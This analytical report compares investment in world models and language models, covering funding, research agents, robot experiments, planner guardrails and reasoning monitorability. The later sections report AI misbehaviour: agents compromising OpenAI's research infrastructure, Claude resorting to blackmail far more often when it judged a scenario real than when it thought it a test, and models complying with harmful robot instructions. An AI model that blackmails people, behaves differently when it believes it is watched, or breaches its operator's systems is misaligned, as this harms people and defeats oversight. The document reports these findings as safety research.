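Anthropic has chosen language models more clearly than the other laboratories have. Its products are built on them, and its published work on robots, such as Project Fetch, mainly tests general-purpose models. This doesn't show whether its researchers think a separate world model will eventually be necessary.

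The position of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is less clear. Its best-known product is the language model Grok, but in 2025 it also hired researchers from Nvidia to work on world models. These few hires show interest, but they are little evidence of how much compute the work receives.

Chinese groups have chosen different routes. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are known mainly for language models. Alibaba's Qwen team also builds language models and has trained some of them to predict digital environments. The start-up Shengshu began with video generation in 2023. In November 2026 it released Motubrain 2.0, a model that lets a robot attempt a new task after seeing a video of a person doing it. Shengshu's founder, Jun Zhu, told Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) that neither language models nor world models can reach general AI alone, and that the two will have to merge. The carmaker XPeng uses its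 X-World model to test driving software and generate examples of rare events.

Chinese governments are also supporting the field. Jiangsu province has a plan to build datasets for physical AI (AI for robots, vehicles and other machines) and has selected 50 trial applications. Beijing has set up a laboratory for general world models. Lihua Zhang, a professor at Fudan University who founded a physics-engine company, thinks China is closer to its foreign rivals in world models than it was in language models, because the number of parameters does not yet decide who leads. He also thinks China's factories, mines and power grids give developers an unusually good place to test their models.

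This would be a sensible strategy for a country with less access to advanced chips, since factories can supply data that chips can't. But Zhang and Zhu both run companies that would benefit from more investment in this area. Two of the younger Chinese companies working on world models have each raised at most tens of millions of dollars, a small fraction of what AMI Labs received in its first round.

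### How much money is involved

Publicly announced funding for physical AI reached $7.38 billion in the first seven months of 2026, compared with $3.77 billion in all of 2025, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights reported by 科技日报. The monthly average rose from about $0.3 billion to about $1.05 billion.

Funding totals depend heavily on what counts as physical AI. *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics* (O'Shei, 2026) cites PitchBook's figure of $27.6 billion for 2025, which covers all of robotics and is more than seven times CB Insights' figure for the same year. *Physical AI's $47.4B Surge* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) gives a still larger total for the first half of 2026, which also includes autonomous vehicles, aerospace and industrial automation. CB Insights' figure may be closer to spending on the models themselves, because *The physical AI models market map*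 (CB Insights, 2026) covers AI models, data infrastructure and monitoring tools. That category also includes vision-language-action models, so the figure does not measure investment in world models alone.

For comparison, AI Funding (2026), a newsletter, lists a single Anthropic deal worth $15 billion in August.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $3.77 billion | Physical-AI funding in all of 2025, CB Insights |
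| $7.38 billion | Physical-AI funding, January to July 2026, CB Insights |
| $27.6 billion | Funding for robotics and physical AI in 2025, PitchBook |
| $47.4 billion | Venture funding including vehicles, aerospace and industrial automation, first half of 2026 |
| $15 billion | One Anthropic deal, August 2026 |
| $10.9 billion | OpenAI's operating loss in one quarter of 2026 |

By the narrow count, the Anthropic deal was worth twice as much as seven months of investment in physical AI. OpenAI lost more in one quarter than the whole field raised in those seven months. At that rate, AMI Labs' seed round would have covered about nine days of OpenAI's losses. OpenAI's spending was higher than its losses, since revenue covered part of it.

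The same contrast appears in China. DeepSeek raised ¥50 billion in June, according to AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of June 2026* (2026). 宋 reports that DeepSeek later invested about ¥141 million, or about 0.3% of that sum, in the stock-market listing of the robot maker Unitree.

Robot companies can still plan to use a lot of compute. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, intends to train its models on up to 100,000 GPUs. If each GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would draw a total of 0.2 gigawatts, one thirtieth of the capacity Meta plans to install using AMD hardware.

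These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the gap between the routes. Google and Nvidia pay for their world models from their own budgets, which counts of start-up funding leave out. Language-model laboratories also spend much of their money on serving customers. But even if the true figure for physical AI were several times CB Insights' total, the language-model laboratories would still be spending much more.

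### Conviction, scarcity, revenue and competition

A shortage of compute explains why OpenAI had to give something up, but not why it chose Sora. According to Axios, all the leading AI companies are short of processing power, yet Google DeepMind kept Genie. Differences in total compute may partly explain this. If a competitive video model needs 20 units of compute, it takes up a fifth of the capacity of a company with 100 units, but only a twentieth for a company with 400. Google has its own chips and a profitable advertising business, so it can probably support a second line of research more easily.

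Revenue helps explain what OpenAI cut. Coding agents save programmers time immediately, and companies will pay for that. Sora used a lot of compute, and its audience was shrinking. Some robot software has started to earn money, but not reliably. 钛媒体 reports that Skild, which makes robot-control software, reached annualised revenue of $100 million within ten months, an unaudited figure. Physical Intelligence, which makes the robot policy π0.5, is valued at $5.6 billion and has no revenue. A company that must soon justify its losses to stock-market investors will tend to favour coding, whatever its researchers think about world models.

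Competition also influenced how OpenAI assigned its people, by Brockman's account. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models had done well in programming contests, but that the company had neglected the messiness of real projects and fallen behind Anthropic. Around mid-2025 it assigned a team to close the gap, and he believed it had since caught up. Competition may also have encouraged AMD to buy World Labs, since Nvidia already had world models. Begeek suggests that AMI Labs has stayed silent because OpenAI or Anthropic could move into any market it revealed.

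Competition also makes the laboratories' choices less informative. If three companies concentrate on coding because each fears losing customers to the other two, their agreement shouldn't count as three independent judgements that language models are the better route to general AI. Investors copy one another too, so the rise in funding for physical AI isn't much evidence for the opposite view.

LeCun is the clearest example of scientific conviction. He left a senior position at one of the world's richest companies for a start-up that may sell nothing for five years. Li founded World Labs on a similar conviction, although she has since sold it at a high price. Such conviction affects where people work as well as how companies divide their budgets. Researchers who disagree with their employer's priorities can leave, and those who remain are then more likely to agree with each other.

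OpenAI's view of world models explains its November decision better than its closure of Sora in March. In March, it was still funding world simulation as a route to robots, so it can't have closed Sora because it thought world models were useless. A shortage of compute and the app's declining popularity are enough to explain the closure. By November, it had seen a general-purpose model control robots well, which fits its stated reason. But it was also under pressure to reduce its losses, and no public evidence shows whether it would have kept the team if it had had plenty of money.

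### What outsiders cannot see

None of these companies publishes how much compute it gives to each route, and the indirect evidence is poor. A job advertisement shows that a company intends to hire, but its removal could mean either that someone took the job or that the company changed its mind. An agreement to install chips gives the total capacity but not how the company uses it. Journalists have investigated OpenAI's data-collection laboratory, but even its size remains uncertain by a factor of about four.

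Reorganisation makes it even harder for outsiders to tell how a laboratory divides its staff. OpenAI's robotics researchers belong to the same department as the people who train GPT models. If 30 of them moved to work on chatbots next year, the change might not appear on any organisation chart, and a doubling of the company's work on robots might be equally hard to notice. Outsiders can at least estimate the size of a separate team.

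There may be no correct figure for how a laboratory divides its compute between the two routes. Suppose a laboratory trains one model on code, pictures, videos and a small number of robot recordings, then uses it both to fix bugs and to move a robot arm. The robot recordings might take up 1% of the training compute, but the robot also depends on what the model learned from the other 99%, so the laboratory could attribute almost any share of the compute to robotics. The same difficulty arises at Google DeepMind when Gemini, a language model, plans the events that Genie, a world model, generates.

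## What the order of priorities means for later progress

Greg Brockman called OpenAI's choice of GPT models over Sora a matter of sequencing. A laboratory that mainly wants robots could also put language models first if it expects language-model agents to soon do much of the robotics research, and faster than people can. Critics reply that some of this work can't be hurried and that a late start may be hard to make up.

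### How much research agents do now

According to OpenAI's September 2026 progress report, *Research acceleration*, the company has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

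The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports from OpenAI's November update that in October, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also depended on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

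People still choose most of the research. OpenAI's staff criticized the agents' judgement and said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the company examined. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Counting completed tasks doesn't show how much sooner a better model arrives. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, but the estimated rate falls to 1.4 times the earlier one if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that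 the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also concerns language models, and research on robots may speed up less.

### When waiting would pay

Suppose, purely for illustration, that robotics needs T years of work at today's pace. A laboratory could wait d years for better agents and then work s times as fast. It would finish sooner by waiting if

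d + T/s < T, which means s > T/(T − d).

With T = 10 and d = 2, s only has to exceed 1.25, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

But part of the work consists of physical trials, and an agent can't make a cup fall faster. If f is the share of the work that doesn't speed up, waiting wins only if

d + T × (f + (1 − f)/s) < T.

| Share of work in physical trials | Speed-up needed for waiting to win | Years to finish after waiting, if s = 1.9 | Years to finish after waiting, if s = 5 |
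|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 70% | 3 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| 80% | No speed-up is enough | 11.1 | 10.4 |

At 80%, the work that agents can speed up would take only two years without them, so even infinitely fast agents couldn't make up for a two-year wait. OpenAI expects a similar effect in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and limit progress.

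The comparison also understates the benefit of starting now, because it assumes that a laboratory that starts now never uses the better agents. Suppose it works at today's pace for two years, then adopts agents that do everything except the trials five times as fast. If trials make up 70% of the work, it finishes in about 8.1 years, while the laboratory that waited needs 9.6. It could finish in 7.6 years by spending the first two years on trials alone and leaving more of the other work to the agents. In practice, some early trials would be wasted, since recordings made with one gripper may be of little use for its successor.

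Waiting to work on robots makes sense only if that work would delay language-model agents. That could be true for OpenAI, which builds the agents itself and is short of compute, but a robot company that can rent GPT-6 Astra doesn't delay them by working on robots.

The agents may also arrive later than planned. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. A slowdown would increase d.

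### Agents at work on real robots

The assumption that physical trials never speed up is too strict. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) put coding agents in charge of up to eight two-armed robots. People supplied a few minutes of examples of success and failure, and gave feedback while the agents wrote programs to reset the scene and judge each attempt. The agents then revised the robots' control programs and training code on their own. They needed about five hours to master Push-T, a block-pushing task, with one robot and about two hours with eight.

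Eight robots were only two and a half times as fast as one. Robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or summarized one another's work, and the agents' token use grew faster than the number of robots. A laboratory can buy eight robots today, so the speedup from adding robots isn't a reason to wait. The agents' own contribution is to save a person from having to stand beside the robot and put the block back.

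Success in simulation was a poor guide to success on real robots. All three agents that Xiao and colleagues tested solved the Push-T task in simulation, but two of them failed it on the robots.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar limits with newer models in *SEAR*. Before the agent could practise a physical task repeatedly, it had to learn a second one, such as taking the banana back out of the bowl. Practice could last up to 12 hours per task, and success rates were higher in practice than on new scenes that people set up. GPT-6 Astra scored 88% when it chose each movement live and 41% when it wrote a program in advance. However, a live attempt typically took 12.8 minutes of robot time, compared with 3.8 for a finished program.

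A rising success rate can also come from trying more often. Wang and colleagues therefore compared one long session with the best of three short ones that used the same total time. On the hardest simulated tasks, two of the five models, which usually found a first solution early, did slightly better with the short sessions. The other three needed the long session.

What agents learn is at least easy to copy. In the same experiments, agents could save useful routines and notes in a library for later tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 46.9% of the hardest tasks with no library, 42.4% with its own library, and 60.6% with one that another model had written. Wang and colleagues warn that libraries can also pass on mistakes. Still, if a latecomer can copy another laboratory's routines, a head start in robotics is worth less than it seems.

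### What a late start could cost

Records from working robots are harder to copy. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026) warns that control over them could become concentrated. The brief recommends that public datasets be an explicit goal of federally funded research.

People are also slower to move than computers. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models in August, those models' reinforcement-learning compute fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. A laboratory could probably move chips from language to robots almost as quickly, but it couldn't replace a team of robot-hand engineers in a week after the team had broken up.

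More seriously, early success may draw so much talent and equipment to one design that nobody finds out whether another was better. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives historical examples of ideas that won because they suited the available hardware and software. Its main example of an idea that lost for a long time is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including the convolutional networks that LeCun and his colleagues trained in 1989. But ordinary processors were badly suited to the calculations, and most specialized AI machines of the period were designed for symbolic logic. Neural networks took off only after researchers began training them on graphics processors designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with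 two cores and four graphics processors.

The history of neural networks is good evidence that a promising approach can be delayed for decades, but not that this happens often. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Neural networks eventually succeeded, and historians would have trouble recognizing an equally good idea that never did.

Hardware is a weak reason to expect the same fate for world models, because JEPAs and video generators run on the same chips as language models. Tran (2026) observes in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, that video-based world models can reuse much of the engineering behind language models, which makes them attractive to investors. Designs that differ more from current ones face a greater risk. For example, capsule networks,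 an alternative design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can sometimes influence the hardware instead. Fei-Fei Li could now try this at AMD.

Lock-in through attention seems more likely. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how a recognized class of models attracts more follow-up research and tuning, which improves its results. Automated researchers could weaken this effect by making unfashionable ideas easy to test, but they could also strengthen it, since Epoch AI found that current models tend to reuse existing ideas. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) reports that an automated researcher typically pursues whichever idea gave the best experimental result, even though that result came from only one of many programs that could implement the idea. An agent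 might therefore abandon a good idea because the first program implemented it poorly. Checking a second program would take more resources with robots.

### Where the two routes could lead

Language models could absorb world modelling, world models could replace language models, or both could remain as layers of one system. Outsiders could see signs of each outcome.

| Outcome | Signs to look for |
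|---|---|
| Language models absorb world modelling | General-purpose models predict the result of an unfamiliar push or grip as well as specialized models do, and adding a separate predictor no longer improves a robot |
| World models displace language models | Systems built around a world model also beat language-model agents at programming and office work |
| Both remain as layers | Developers can replace one layer without retraining the other, and combined systems keep beating single models that cost as much to run |

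Some of the SEAR results favour absorption. The agents could call π0.5, the vision-language-action model, but almost none of their final programs did. On the hardest simulated tasks, a text-only model beat a model with image input and the same general-ability score. This suggests that reasoning about what went wrong can matter more than seeing it directly. It doesn't show that robots can do without images, because the text-only model still relied on vision software to locate objects.

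The idea that world models will displace language-model agents has the least support, because no world-model company has shown a system that rivals those agents at programming. A strong programming result from one of these companies would be more informative than another robot demonstration.

Liang and colleagues propose a layered system as a hypothesis to test. A reasoning model would specify an intended change, such as "the cup is upright in the rack", and other software would choose the tools and motor commands, then check the result. Ideally, a new gripper would need only a new adapter, with no change to the reasoning model. Tran suggests a different combination, in which video generators provide worlds for robots to train in and latent models do the planning.

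### Planners with guardrails

LeCun argues that a planner with explicit objectives would be safer than a language model. Training can make harmful output from a language model less likely but can't rule it out. A planner can have *guardrails*, which are extra costs or limits that apply to every plan. In simplified form, it looks for the actions that

minimize C(predicted final state), subject to G(s) ≤ 0 for every predicted state s.

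C measures how far the robot is from its goal. G could be positive whenever a blade comes within half a metre of a person. The planner would then reject any plan it predicts would break this limit, however someone worded the request. In LeCun's 2022 design, part of the cost function is also fixed, so training can't alter it. Such a planner would be a clear improvement on the language models in the RoboHarm test, which seldom refused instructions to stab or burn.

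However, the limit applies only to the states the world model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that a child will stay still, a dangerous plan will satisfy the limit. A planner may even be more likely to choose such plans, because its search for a high-scoring plan can exploit the model's errors, just as policies trained in simulators exploit the simulators' errors.

Somebody also has to define G. A JEPA's latent state is a list of numbers, none of them labelled "child". Developers could train a detector to find children in it, but the detector would fail if the encoder had discarded the details it needs. Even with a working detector, a limit that keeps a child at least half a metre from a blade is easy to write, but one that covers every way of harming someone would be far harder.

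LeCun plans to make robots faster by training a policy to copy the planner's actions. The trained policy can act without predicting anything, so the guardrail no longer checks what it does. Engineers would then have to rely on the same external limits on speed and force that a robot run by a language model needs, which reduces the advantage LeCun claims for planners.

### Reasoning in words and plans in numbers

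An agent that fixes a bug usually writes out some reasoning first, and a person or another program can read it before the agent acts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, published by the policy institute IAPS, urges policymakers to ensure that such reasoning remains readable.

Written reasoning is useful evidence even though a model can omit or misstate what influenced it. Tran cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude used blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that the scenario was real, but in 6.5% when it believed the scenario was a test. Researchers could make this comparison because Claude had written down what it believed.

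A latent planner's record has a different weakness. The predicted states and their scores actually determine which action the planner takes, so an engineer who saves them can reproduce the decision exactly, but they are numbers that people can't readily interpret. This may explain an apparent contradiction in Tran's primer. It describes JEPA-style models as inherently opaque, but also reports a claim by Nabla, a clinical AI company that works with AMI Labs, that such systems reason over an explicit, traceable state and so give regulators a clear audit trail. Both can be true, because an engineer might establish that a system recommended a treatment because its predicted state scored best, without knowing what that state meant for the patient.

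Developers can train a decoder to turn latent states into pictures, though the decoder may add plausible details that the planner never represented. Liang and colleagues suggest that a model should output each predicted consequence with its time span, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it holds. Other software could then check the prediction before the robot moves and compare it with the outcome afterwards.

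### Questions for regulators

Oversight may also suffer from lock-in. Because language models came first, developers and safety institutes designed most of their evaluations for systems whose output people can read. Tran puts two questions to policymakers: who should test and certify a system that uses a world model, and which existing rules apply to it? She points out that the US Defense Department's manual for testing AI systems covers attacks by adversaries, but doesn't require anyone to check whether the simulated world a system trained in was trustworthy.

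That omission could matter because inspectors can't judge a simulator by its appearance. In one experiment that Tran describes, researchers altered the spatial data used by a driving simulator so that vehicles appeared or went missing in its videos. The attack succeeded up to 55% of the time, and the videos still looked normal. Training on them made a driving system's planning about 20% worse. A separate study of video generators found almost no correlation between visual realism and physical accuracy. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of Stanford HAI's brief, no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

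Tran also asks how regulators should treat systems whose faults may appear only after deployment. She expects more reliance on monitoring, recalls, liability and software that can intervene while a system runs. For a robot working near people, this software seems the most important measure because it could prevent an injury that would otherwise lead to a recall.

Tran's other two questions are whether officials are keeping up with a field that includes factories and engine makers as well as a few AI laboratories, and whether strategic competitors are prioritizing world models. Chinese researchers named world models as a priority in a 2025 roadmap, and American export controls restrict chips but not the data that Chinese factories produce. She concludes that China has a deliberate, state-backed lead. The roadmap and the factory data are good evidence of intent and of a useful resource, but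 only a comparison of the models could show a lead.
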